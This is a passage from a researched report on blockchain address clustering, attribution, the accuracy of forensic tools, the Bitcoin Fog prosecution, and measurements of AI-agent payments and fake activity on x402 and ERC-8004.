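A careful developer could fund each agent separately through an exchange and never send money between them. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) addresses this case by comparing what wallets do and when. It turns each wallet's history into a string of symbols that record the rhythm, structure and apparent purpose of its transactions, and then measures how well two strings compress together:

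NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of the first and second histories, and C(xy) is the compressed length of the two joined together. If two histories compress to 1,000 and 1,100 bytes separately and to 1,200 bytes together, the distance is 200/1,100, or about 0.18, because the second history adds little that was not in the first. If they compressed to 2,050 bytes together, the distance would be about 0.95, which would suggest that they had little in common.

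The method produces candidates for an auditor to check but does not prove common control. Two strangers who run the same trading software could have very similar histories. Similarity would be even weaker evidence among AI agents, because thousands of unrelated people may use the same model and tools.

### Links from reused keys

All the rules above depend on how people usually behave. Reused keys give firmer links because only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature.

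One public key can generate a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address that look unrelated. The owner's first payment from an address usually puts the key, or enough data to calculate it, on the ledger. Stütz, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies*, collected keys from six cryptocurrencies and found more than 1.4 million that people had used to sign payments in at least two. They distinguish signing from receiving because anyone can send coins to an address derived from someone else's public key.

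Key reuse also lets an analyst transfer Bitcoin clusters to Ethereum. If the firm used the key for A to create its Ethereum address E, and the key for B to create F, then the Bitcoin payment from A and B would connect E and F, even if E and F had never dealt with each other or with the same exchange. Stütz and colleagues grouped 497,289 Ethereum addresses into 62,681 clusters this way. The links between keys and addresses are very reliable, but any errors in the Bitcoin clusters carry over to the Ethereum clusters. The clusters also cover only a tiny part of Ethereum, from which the researchers extracted 226 million public keys.

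Other shared keys can also be used to group addresses. On Cardano, many payment addresses refer to a staking key, which controls the rewards for helping to run the network. Chegenizadeh and colleagues group addresses that refer to the same staking key, because few people would let a stranger withdraw their rewards.

Smolenkova, Larionov and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, tested links from reused keys and links from the change-address rule in software that looks for illicit Bitcoin payments. The key-based links improved the results, while the change-address links did not and sometimes made them worse. The researchers describe key-based links as free of false merges, which is true of the keys but not always of the people using them. The thief who robbed bZx signed with a developer's stolen key, and a developer who keeps a copy of an agent's key can sign as the agent does. Some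 systems also let several parties jointly produce a single signature.

A key reused on several blockchains is excellent evidence that the same party controls the addresses, but an agent can easily avoid this link by generating a new key for each blockchain.

### Attaching a name

Even a perfectly accurate cluster of addresses is anonymous until somebody links at least one of them to a real person or organization. This step, called attribution, can start with an ordinary purchase, such as a cup of coffee.

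#### Test purchases

Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted which addresses each service used. This identified 1,070 addresses. Clustering then let them put names to more than 1.8 million.

The same approach would work well against the example firm. An investigator could buy its cheapest analysis and see where the payment went. The firm's customers and contractors each already know at least one address it has used. However, the name they could supply is that of a website or brand, which might not lead to any person or company if the firm is unregistered.

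#### Public labels and leaks

Charities publish their addresses to collect donations, and a DAO registered in Wyoming may disclose its address in its filing. Other labels tying addresses to names come from forums and volunteers. Meiklejohn and colleagues collected more than 5,000 labels from one website but trusted them less than the labels they got from their own purchases.

Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2019) warn that address labels can mislead. The label "ransomware" could mean that an address belongs to an extortionist or to a victim who paid one. Somebody might also attach a false label on purpose, and clustering would spread it to every other address in the group.

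Leaked business records can reveal who owns an address without mentioning the address. Documents made public during the bankruptcy of the crypto company Celsius listed customers' names with the dates, assets and exact amounts of their deposits and withdrawals. Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026), in *Pseudonymity at Risk*, simulated such a leak with Ethereum data. The day, the asset and the exact amount were enough to potentially identify more than 85% of depositors. An invoice from the example firm for $9,847.13 in stablecoins, dated March 3, could be just as revealing, though a round payment of $10,000 would be harder to pick out.

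#### Seized records and requests to exchanges

The most useful names usually come from exchanges, which must identify their customers. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (Deuber, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical criminal case. Investigators seize an illegal online marketplace and find a wallet that it presumably used to pay its operator. They trace the payments to the operator's own wallet, and from there to an account at an exchange, even though the operator tried to disguise the connection. The exchange gives them the customer's details. They then put the suspect under electronic surveillance and search the suspect's premises.

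The law requires stronger evidence for more intrusive investigative steps. In Germany, an initial suspicion based on established facts justifies the blockchain analysis and the request to the exchange. In the United States, neither step requires probable cause. In both countries, surveillance and searches require a stronger suspicion against a particular person. Deuber and colleagues warn that a cluster containing several people's addresses might not meet that standard, and that a court might then exclude the evidence.

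A retailer owed $80,000 has no police powers, so it would probably have to sue and ask the court to order the exchange to identify the account holder. If the example firm never used an exchange itself, the account might belong to a contractor who had sold the firm's stablecoins to pay the rent. The contractor could explain how the firm hired and instructed people, but might not know who controlled it.

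### Company registers and blockchains compared

If the example firm used a company only for customers who pay through a bank, the company would appear in the register and the wallet on the blockchain. An exchange account in the company's name could link the two, but the exchange's customer records are not public.

| | Company register | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The company's name and, in Britain, its directors' names | None, until somebody connects an address to a name |
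| Controllers | Britain lists most people with significant control; Delaware doesn't | Addresses that probably have the same controller, who remains anonymous |
| Assets | Totals in a British company's accounts; nothing in Delaware's certificates | The tokens at each address, but not bank deposits or equipment |
| Payments | No individual payments | The amount, time and addresses of each payment, unless a mixer or privacy coin hides them |
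| Timeliness | As current as the last filing, which may be many months old | Usually current within minutes |
| Coverage | Every company registered there, whether or not it uses crypto | Every address used on that blockchain, whether or not a company is behind it, but not transfers between customers inside an exchange |

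## How accurate address clustering is and what it cannot see

A cluster meant to represent one entity can include addresses that belong to somebody else and leave out addresses that belong to that entity. Precision is the share of the cluster's addresses that belong to the entity, and recall is the share of the entity's addresses that the cluster contains.

Suppose the example firm receives its $30,000 a month of crypto income at 100 addresses, with $300 going to each. An analyst groups 80 addresses as the firm's, but 20 of them belong to strangers and also receive $300 a month each.

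| | Addresses | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's addresses in the cluster | 60 | $18,000 |
| Strangers' addresses in the cluster | 20 | $6,000 |
| The firm's addresses left out | 40 | $12,000 |

Precision is 60/80, or 75%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. The analyst would put the firm's crypto income at $24,000, which is only a fifth too low because the two errors partly cancel out. The analyst's picture of the firm's connections would be much less accurate, because the strangers' customers and suppliers would all seem to deal with the firm, and anyone who dealt only with the firm's other 40 addresses would be missing.

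An analyst who knew both rates could correct the size of the cluster:

true number of addresses = addresses in the cluster × precision / recall

Here that gives 80 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 100. But measuring the rates requires a list of the entity's real addresses, and an analyst who had that list wouldn't need the cluster. *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025) argues that without such lists nobody can give a precise error rate for any clustering method, which makes the results harder to defend in court. The paper instead simulates Bitcoin transactions, so that the true owner of every address is known. A simulation gives exact error rates only for users who behave as its designers expected. Two recent studies used real address lists instead.

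### Chainalysis and three seized services

*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the attributions sold by Chainalysis, the largest blockchain-analysis company, with the internal records of three services that police had seized: the mixer BestMixer and the illegal online marketplaces Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. The researchers interviewed investigators about how they trace crypto, then scored Chainalysis in three ways that matched this work, by comparing addresses, flows of money, and the roles that addresses played.

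Chainalysis found between 24.54% and 94.85% of a service's addresses, with false positives below 0.5%. Lubbertsen and colleagues therefore call the attributions a reliable lower bound. An investigator could say with some confidence that a service was at least as large as its cluster, but could not tell whether it was slightly larger or four times larger.

Some addresses matter much more than others. If 70% of a marketplace's money passes through ten of its 1,000 addresses, an analyst who finds only those ten (1% of the total) can follow most of the money. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that high coverage depended on attributing certain key addresses. For the example firm, the key address is probably the one it uses to pay for computing.

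Coverage also changed over time, so the date of an estimate matters. Chainalysis first estimated that illicit addresses received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, the company's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate to $46.1 billion. Much of the increase came from newly identified types of organization, such as vendors operating through the Huione marketplace, so the revision doesn't mean that Chainalysis had missed half of every known cluster. It does suggest that the first figure for a new organization is likely to be low.

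When Lubbertsen and colleagues added a second provider, they found the results hard to generalize. A good score for one company's software on a drug market is therefore limited evidence of how accurate clustering would be with another company's software, or for a small business that sells data analysis.

### The multi-input rule and European crypto companies

Legitimate companies know their own addresses, and European law requires some crypto companies to report them. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to test the multi-input rule, which groups addresses that fund the same payment, and scored it with nine metrics.

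On the reported addresses alone, the rule did well. It never merged two of the reporting companies, and it put 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same company into the same cluster. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (Fröwis et al., 2019) cites an older test in which the rule also did well, linking 69.34% of addresses on average.

The rule did much worse when Müller and colleagues scored the full clusters, including addresses that no company had reported. Precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44, and the rule failed almost completely for some companies.

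The good result on pairs came from one large company. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of addresses, so a company with 20 times as many addresses has about 400 times as many pairs. In the invented example below, the rule puts 850 of the large company's addresses in one cluster and leaves every other address on its own.

| Company | Addresses | Pairs of addresses | Pairs the rule finds |
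|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 499,500 | 360,825 |
| First small company | 50 | 1,225 | 0 |
| Second small company | 50 | 1,225 | 0 |

The rule finds 72% of all pairs, but none in the two smaller of the three companies. If each company counted equally, the average would be 24%. The example firm would be one of the small companies.

Scoring only reported addresses can also hide false links. Say the large company's cluster contains 2,350 addresses, of which 850 are on its report and 1,500 are on nobody's. A test restricted to reported addresses would see 850 correct groupings and no mistakes. A test of the whole cluster would give a precision of 850/2,350, or 36%. (If the company had left some of its own addresses off the report, the true figure would be higher.)

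The scores for full clusters matter more to someone investigating an unregistered organization. The organization will not have reported any addresses, so the investigator has to work with the whole cluster, including any addresses that belong to strangers.

### Why the two results are so far apart

| | Lubbertsen and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | A commercial product that combines clustering rules with labels | The multi-input rule alone |
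| Whose addresses | Three criminal services | European crypto companies |
| Source of the true answers | Records of seized services | Reports required by law |
| How they scored it | Addresses, money flows and address roles | Nine metrics, some for reported addresses and some for full clusters |
| Wrongly included addresses | Under 0.5% false positives | Precision of 0.36 for full clusters |
| Missed addresses | Coverage of 24.54% to 94.85% | Recall of 0.44 for full clusters |

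The findings on missed addresses are broadly compatible, since a recall of 44% would fall well within the range for Chainalysis. The apparent contradiction in the findings on wrongly included addresses probably comes mostly from what each study tested. Unlike the multi-input rule, a commercial provider can leave out joint payments, refuse suspicious merges and correct a cluster by hand. It also has good reason to be cautious, because its customers include police forces and banks that may act on its labels.

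Attention from investigators and analysts may also explain some of this. Hansa Market and Wall Street Market were famous targets, so they had good reason to make test purchases and collect labels there. A firm that sells sales analyses to shops would get little of this attention until somebody had a reason to look for it. Its cluster might then be built mainly from general rules, so Müller and colleagues' results may be a better guide to the cluster's accuracy.

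### Errors about size and connections

The two kinds of error affect a judgment about an unregistered organization differently.

| Error | Effect on apparent size | Effect on apparent connections |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster includes strangers' addresses | Usually too large | Adds people who never dealt with the organization |
| The cluster leaves out the organization's addresses | Usually too small | Omits real customers, suppliers and owners |
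| The cluster is right but the name is wrong | Right | Connects the business to the wrong person |

A missing address usually makes an organization look smaller, but it can also make one look bigger. If a firm earns $30,000 in crypto in a month and moves $20,000 of savings from an address outside its cluster to one inside, the transfer looks like a payment from a customer. The analyst would put that month's crypto income at $50,000. If the firm moved the savings the other way, it would seem to have paid a $20,000 bill.

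Missed links matter most when one owner has many small businesses. The developer with a thousand agents that each earn $200 a week takes in $200,000 a week in total. A clustering method might sort the agents' addresses into ten groups of a hundred agents each. Every group would contain only that developer's agents, so precision would be perfect, but recall, measured by pairs of agents, would be only about 10%. The largest business an outsider could see would earn $20,000 a week, and a regulator might conclude that ten small firms were competing with one another.

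A false merge would mislead the regulator in the opposite direction. If the method combined these agents with a thousand belonging to other people, they would appear to be a single business with $400,000 a week in revenue, even though nobody owned or ran such a business.

How much error is acceptable depends on how the cluster will be used. A journalist looking for leads can tolerate a cluster in which a third of the addresses belong to other people, because each lead still has to be checked. The same cluster would be a poor basis for asking a stablecoin issuer to freeze every address in it. Fröwis and colleagues warn that bad clusters can lead to false convictions as well as missed ones. Müller and colleagues argue that when judges and prosecutors use a cluster to justify suspicion, seize assets before trial or prove guilt, they need to consider which metric and which entity a reliability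 figure refers to.

### United States v. Sterlingov

A dispute about Chainalysis's accuracy reached a jury in the case of Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden. US authorities arrested him in 2021 and accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, an early mixer that took custody of its users' bitcoin. The government claimed that the mixer handled close to $336 million, including $78 million connected to darknet markets, according to L33tz and Baydakova's coverage of the appeal for The Rage. The jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024 of conspiracy to launder money and of operating without the required licenses. He was sentenced to 150 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*).

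The prosecution combined clustering with other evidence. No BS Bitcoin's *Bitcoin Fog User Roman Sterlingov Gets 12.5 Years*, which is sympathetic to Sterlingov, says the original charges combined blockchain tracing, matching internet addresses and connections between online accounts. *Unmixing the Mix* (Tippe and Deckers, 2025) identifies the breakthrough as tracing the bitcoin that paid for hosting the mixer's domain. The example firm could be traced in the same way, because it also has to pay for its website.

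#### The defense's objections

Critics of the prosecution objected that the software was proprietary. *Problems with Heuristics in Crypto Tracing*, an article from a criminal defense practice in Florida, complains that defense lawyers have to question an expert about conclusions from an algorithm whose exact logic and thresholds cannot be independently reviewed. It also says that Chainalysis relies on three main kinds of clustering rule, the first of which is the multi-input rule. Testing that rule would therefore resolve only part of the dispute.

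ChainArgos, another blockchain-analysis company, filed a brief with the appeals court in September 2025. According to *Roman Sterlingov*, a page that campaigns for a pardon, the brief showed that the trial evidence involved addresses outside Chainalysis's own clusters for Bitcoin Fog. Chainalysis filed a brief supporting the government in February 2026. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome.

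ChainArgos's objection is weaker than it looks. If Chainalysis's clusters give only a lower bound, they will miss many of a mixer's addresses, so an address outside the cluster may still belong to the mixer. But the low false-positive rate that Lubbertsen and colleagues measured applies to the addresses that Chainalysis does attribute. The prosecution needs separate evidence to connect any others to the mixer.

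#### The rulings

The trial judge, Randolph Moss, found the software "sufficiently reliable". He said the government's purpose did not require absolute precision, and that the software would still be valuable if it were right only 80% or 90% of the time.

This view is sensible for a single piece of evidence among several, but risky for a long chain of inferences. If an investigator needs five links in a row to connect the example firm's wallet to its developer, and each is independently right 80% of the time, the whole chain is right only 33% of the time. At 90% per link, it is right 59% of the time. An exchange account or a hosting bill that points to the same developer would make the conclusion much stronger.

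Sterlingov appealed mainly on the grounds that no crime took place in the District of Columbia and that the government relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments in May 2026 and later upheld the conviction. It found the forensic evidence reliable enough and the connection to the District adequate, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

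The pardon campaign exaggerated when it warned that, if the conviction stood, anyone could be convicted on the basis of unverified proprietary software. The government had other evidence, and future defendants can still challenge how software was used in their own cases. They also have better material for doing so, since Lubbertsen's and Müller's studies both appeared after Sterlingov's trial. The courts decided that a jury could hear the evidence, which is a lower standard than finding that the clusters were accurate. The rulings therefore don't show how much of an AI-run firm's business a cluster captures.

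### Where the trail breaks

Even a perfect clustering rule would miss some activity, because the ledger doesn't record it or records it in a form that hides who paid whom. An observer can often recover part of this activity from other evidence.

#### Joint transactions

Suppose the example firm and nine strangers each put 0.1 bitcoin into a joint payment, and each gets 0.1 bitcoin back at a new address. The ledger shows the ten new addresses but not which one is the firm's. Leaving the payment out of the clustering avoids a false merge, but it doesn't help an analyst follow the firm's money.

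The observer still knows when the firm took part and how much it put in. If the firm later spends the new coins together with some of its old ones, the observer can link them again. Until then, the observer might count the mixed money as spent and so underestimate the firm's savings by up to the amount it mixed.

These joint payments are common enough to matter. Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues (2026) report in *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool* that services with a central coordinator, which organizes the payments, have mixed more than 391,000 bitcoins since 2018. In June 2024, law enforcement action led the coordinators for the three leading designs to shut down. A coordinator is therefore a weak point, but shutting one down does not reveal who owned the coins it had already mixed.

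#### Mixers

If the example firm deposits 100 ether in a mixer and an unfamiliar address later withdraws 100 ether, any of hundreds of other users might have made that withdrawal. The observer can no longer trace the firm's spending and may treat the receiving address as a new, unrelated business.

Users often give away the connection themselves. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, studied Tornado Cash, the mixer whose immutable pools a US court held were not property, on three blockchains. They used three rules to reconnect deposits with withdrawals:

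- *Address reuse.* The same address appears on both sides of the mixer.
- *Transactional linkage.* Transactions outside the mixer connect a depositing address with a withdrawing one.
- *First in, first out.* The rule matches deposits with withdrawals in order of time.

The evidence gets weaker down the list. An address that appears on both sides is very strong evidence of common control, whereas the third rule is a guess based on timing. Suppose the firm deposits on Monday, a trader on Tuesday and a charity on Wednesday. If the trader withdraws first, then the charity, then the firm, matching withdrawals to deposits in order gets all three wrong. An observer using these matches would attribute the trader's transactions to the firm and the firm's to the charity.

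Investigators who seize a mixer that kept records may also find the missing links between deposits and withdrawals in its files. BestMixer's records were complete enough for Lubbertsen and colleagues to use as ground truth. *Beyond the Blend* (de Haan, 2025) studied whether machine learning could find a relationship between known mixer users' transactions before and after mixing. Such a method might shorten a list of candidate addresses, but two customers with similar habits would still be easy to confuse.

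Tippe and Deckers conclude that blockchain analysis alone has significant limits and that traditional investigation remains essential. In their examples, the FBI found ChipMixer, another mixer, by identifying the internet address of its hidden website, and Bitcoin Fog's weak point was its hosting bill. Both mixers depended on servers, as an AI-run organization would.

#### Privacy coins

Most blockchains publish the amount of each payment and the addresses involved. Privacy coins such as Monero are designed to hide these details, so an observer can't simply add up what an organization has received. Address clustering has little data to use when the ledger doesn't openly show which addresses paid together.

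Published totals can look more complete than they are. Chainalysis (2024) said its crypto crime estimates did not include privacy coins like Monero. If the example firm earned $10,000 of its $30,000 monthly crypto income in Monero, someone who looked only at public ledgers would see the other $20,000 and might not realize there was more.

The points where money enters and leaves are easier to observe. If the firm changed $20,000 of stablecoins into Monero through an exchange, the stablecoin payment to the exchange would be public, and the exchange would know which customer made the trade. Customers and contractors would also know what they had paid or received. But an agent that earned and spent only Monero might never use an exchange, and an outsider would have to start investigating from its website, its suppliers or a cooperative customer.

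#### Transfers between blockchains

Many organizations use more than one blockchain. Suppose the firm sends $20,000 in stablecoins from Ethereum to Polygon, a cheaper network, through a bridge. The money goes to the bridge on Ethereum, and about the same amount arrives on Polygon at an address with no history. An observer who studied only Ethereum would think the firm had spent the money, and one who studied only Polygon might take it for a customer's payment.

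An observer can try to match transfers into a bridge with transfers out of it. If $20,000 entered at 2:02 p.m. and $19,990 came out four minutes later, the two transfers are probably related, unless many customers were moving similar amounts at the time. Some bridges publish enough information to match transfers directly. A key reused on both blockchains would be better evidence than similar amounts and times.

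Longer routes through several services are harder to follow. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025) describes decentralized finance, where smart contracts replace banks and brokers, as well suited to financial crime because it is technically complex and lacks central oversight. An investigator may find that no company along the route has customer records to hand over. This mainly hides the connections between parts of the business, each of which may still be fully visible on its own blockchain.

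#### Exchanges' internal ledgers

When two customers of the same exchange pay each other, the exchange can change the balances in its own database without recording the payment on a blockchain. Suppose the firm sends $8,000 to its exchange account and uses it to pay four contractors who have accounts there. The public ledger shows only the $8,000 payment into the exchange. If the contractors later withdraw their money, the exchange sends it from its own wallets, along with thousands of other withdrawals.

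The observer can no longer see the contractors, who are the best evidence that the firm has people working for it. The firm's total spending still looks right, but its only visible connection is to a large exchange that almost everyone uses. If the observer mistakenly included the exchange's main wallet in the firm's cluster, the firm would appear to hold billions of dollars and deal with millions of people.

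The missing records exist and include names. Anyone who obtained them, most likely the police, could reconstruct all four payments more reliably than with any clustering rule.

#### Agreements that never reach a ledger

A blockchain records payments but usually not the promises behind them. The firm's wallet may hold $144,000 in savings even though the firm owes the retailer $80,000 for a faulty analysis. Nothing about the debt would appear on the ledger until the firm paid it, so an outsider would think the firm had more than twice the $64,000 it would have left after paying.

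Regular payments can reveal some obligations. If the firm sends $4,000 to the same address on the first of every month, the recipient may be a landlord. The payments don't show whether the lease has two months left or two years, a difference of $88,000 in what the firm owes. They also don't show whether the recipient is instead a lender who can take over the business after a missed payment.

Outsiders have to look for the terms in other evidence, such as emails, invoices and court filings. A fingerprint of the kind used in the American Arbitration Association's protocol would be little help to an outsider without a copy of the terms, because nobody can reconstruct them from the fingerprint alone.

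Agreements about ownership are the hardest to discover. Two developers might agree by email to split the firm's profits equally but leave everything in the wallet for the first three years, so the ledger would contain no payment to either of them during that time. Even a cluster with perfect precision and recall would show only what the firm held and whom it paid, not the agreement that might make the developers partners and personally liable for the firm's debts.

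## Telling AI-run from human-run activity on a blockchain

The example firm's wallet sends a contractor $2,000 at 3:12 a.m. The developer may have been up late paying bills, a payroll script may have run on schedule, or an AI agent may have judged the contractor's work good enough and paid for it, with or without the developer's knowledge. The ledger entry could be identical in all three cases. So even if clustering correctly links a hundred addresses to one party, it doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent is making the decisions.

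Software can send a payment that a human chose, and an AI agent can choose payments to pursue a goal that a human set. In Gong's account, the agent may start the transaction, but a human or institution remains the principal it acts for. Most of the research tests only whether software sent the payment, which is easier to detect than who directs the software.

### Older tests for bots

*Detecting Bot Activity in the Ethereum Blockchain Network* (2018) examined the gaps between consecutive transactions. People tend to leave gaps of widely varying length, so many gaps of exactly the same length suggested bots. The suspicious transactions often also had the same amount or recipient.

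Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, trained models on 270 addresses that human annotators had labeled as 133 humans and 137 bots. The best models matched the labels 83% of the time. The most useful clues included how often and at what hours an address sent transactions, and whether its pauses were long enough to suggest sleep. To measure this, the researchers averaged the longest pause in each two-day period of an address's history. If the example firm's developer paid bills by hand between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., the average would be at least ten hours. A program that made a payment every 20 minutes would average 20 minutes.

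The annotators had no independent record of who was behind each address, so the 83% measures agreement with their judgment. The definition of a bot was also broad, covering any address from which software had ever sent a transaction without human oversight. A firm could qualify whether its developer checks the accounts every evening or left two years ago.

### When honest customers are software

The old signs of automation were useful when most honest users were people. Ling and colleagues argue that these signs mostly stop working for x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for each data request, because its honest users are software too.

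| Sign | Why it looked suspicious | Ordinary reason among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| High speed and volume | Few people make hundreds of payments an hour | The agent buys data one call at a time |
| Regular timing | A script may be trading with no real customer | The agent checks prices on a schedule |
| Identical small sums | Somebody may have scripted the trades | The seller charges a fixed price per call |
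| One funder for many wallets | One person may be posing as many | A wallet company tops up its customers' agents from one account |

The example firm would fail most of these tests. If it makes 100,000 one-cent calls a month, it pays the same provider the same amount about every 26 seconds, day and night.

Another popular rule, that a wallet used only briefly probably belongs to a bot, also did badly. About 2% of the payers behind the most suspicious x402 activity were active on only one day, compared with 73% of all payers.

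Ling and colleagues put the most trust in tracing where the money ends up. Suppose somebody gives ten wallets $100 each, the wallets buy data from a seller that the same person owns, and the seller sends the $1,000 back to the original address. The payments may look like a busy market, but no outsider has received anything. A facilitator, the service that relays an x402 payment, passes the money to the seller and has no reason to return it to whoever funded the buyer, so a closed loop is good evidence that no independent trade took place. The test gives the same result whether a person or an AI agent set up the loop, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

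### What 136.7 million payments consisted of

Ling and colleagues applied this test to x402 payments on Base, a low-cost blockchain linked to Ethereum, over the 280 days ending June 23, 2026. Transactions on Base aren't labeled as x402 payments, so they looked for transfers of the stablecoin USDC that used a signed authorization and went through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

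They then linked wallets that shared a funder (not counting exchanges and similar services) or a custom-made address ending. Finally, they sorted every payment by what they could establish about it from the ledger.

| Type of payment | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer paid itself, or the money never left a closed cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
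| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer is in no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other.

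The largest internal cluster centered on an operator called lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the funder. Ling and colleagues classified the payments as internal rather than fictitious because a little money left the cluster.

Internal payments may include genuine purchases. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might record purchases this way, much as a payment processor moves money between its own accounts. The evidence linking wallets also varies in strength. Fictitious and internal payments together make up 84.98% of the total, but the share falls to 72.38% if wallets linked only by shared funding are treated as unrelated.

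#### How much was independent trade?

The ledger gives only a wide range for the value of genuine trade between independent parties. The upper limit, $20.3 million, assumes that all the internal and unattributed payments were genuine. The lower figure, $187,861, is the amount that services in the main public catalog received from payers with no detected connection to them.

The upper limit is more than 100 times the lower figure. It is also more reliable because it excludes only payments that demonstrably went nowhere. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a link between a buyer and a seller doesn't prove they are unrelated, so even the $187,861 could include some disguised self-dealing. But that figure also leaves out every private service that never joined the catalog.

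Faking payments was cheap and sometimes worthwhile. The facilitators covered the network fees, an estimated $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. Services with many payments placed higher in public rankings, and promoters of some tokens cited high payment totals. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee on January 1, 2026, activity fell sharply. Some big operators were winding down around the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

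#### The day-night rhythm

One sign based on timing, the strength of a payer's daily rhythm, still held up. Among payers with at least 50 payments, those who bought from advertised services were much more active at some hours than at others, while those behind fictitious activity were almost equally active around the clock. If an analyst picked one payer from each group at random, the customer would have the stronger daily rhythm 85% of the time.

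The rhythm of the payments is evidence that human demand drives them, directly or indirectly, but it is poor evidence that humans control them. If shops order analyses from the example firm during business hours, its agents will buy more data during those hours even if nobody has supervised them for a year. A closely supervised firm that updates its figures around the clock would look more machine-run.

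### How many of the buyers are AI agents?

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to estimate how much x402 commerce comes from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. The article comes from TRM Labs, a blockchain-analysis company that sells monitoring tools. It covers $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million.

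Hodge then applied two tests. The looser one counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. The agents' estimated share was 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the looser test and 0.6% (about $154,000) under the stricter one.

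Both figures depend on the assumption that agents vary their purchases while scripts keep buying the same thing. Hodge admits that this assumption may miss agents with a single purpose. An AI agent makes all of the example firm's data purchases, but they would fail even the looser test because every call costs one cent. A simple script that bought three products at different prices could pass.

Headline totals are even less reliable. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million in a news report, about $3 million recorded on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed suspected wash trades (trades with the same party on both sides). Levine works for an investor in crypto companies, but the final figure is the least flattering of the three to the industry.

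#### A larger survey

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover more ground but do not try to separate genuine payments from manufactured ones. They counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total. They describe this as an active market with 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers.

The later survey's total averages about 388,000 payments a day, well above the 145,500 that Ling and colleagues found for January to June. But Ling and colleagues also found that a single pair of addresses raised the daily total by about 395,000 when it became active in June. That is more than the later survey's daily average, so the higher figure does not necessarily reflect real growth. The number of sellers also proves little, since one operator can create thousands of receiving addresses for free.

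Jin and colleagues also followed 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offered tools to other software. Of these, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January, for a total of 87,359. The researchers caution that a transaction from a linked wallet does not prove that an agent initiated it.

### A voluntary register of agents

An outsider could avoid much of this guesswork if AI agents identified themselves. ERC-8004, a standard that reached Ethereum's main network in January 2026, lets them do so in a register on the blockchain.

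Whoever registers an agent receives a numbered token that represents it. The token can point to a file describing what the agent does, where to reach it and which other blockchains it uses. The register can also record a wallet for the agent's payments. A second register collects ratings from customers. The design includes a third for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong, Li and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains they studied (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

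By May 13, 2026, those blockchains held 173,473 registrations, but most did not lead to a working agent. Only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, roughly 12,000 in all, had a valid file with at least one service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live, but they relied on what each file declared. More than half the entries on Ethereum had no file, and people had created nearly half of them in batches, with up to 182 in one transaction.

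Jin and colleagues later counted 386,665 registrations across 26 blockchains. Most of the increase came from BNB Smart Chain and from networks that the earlier study did not cover. The later survey found fewer entries on Base (40,591, down from 50,985) and on Ethereum (29,172, down from 32,343). The earlier study used the registers' own records, while the later one used a public website's totals, so their counting methods probably differ. Comparing the two is therefore a poor way to estimate how fast the number of agents is growing.

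#### Ratings and fake reviewers

The contract that holds the ratings stops an agent's registered owner from rating the agent, but the owner can still do so from a new wallet. To look for such workarounds, Xiong and colleagues traced which address first funded each reviewer's wallet. They flagged reviewers who shared a first funder as coordinated fakes. The flagged reviewers made up 73.5% of all reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

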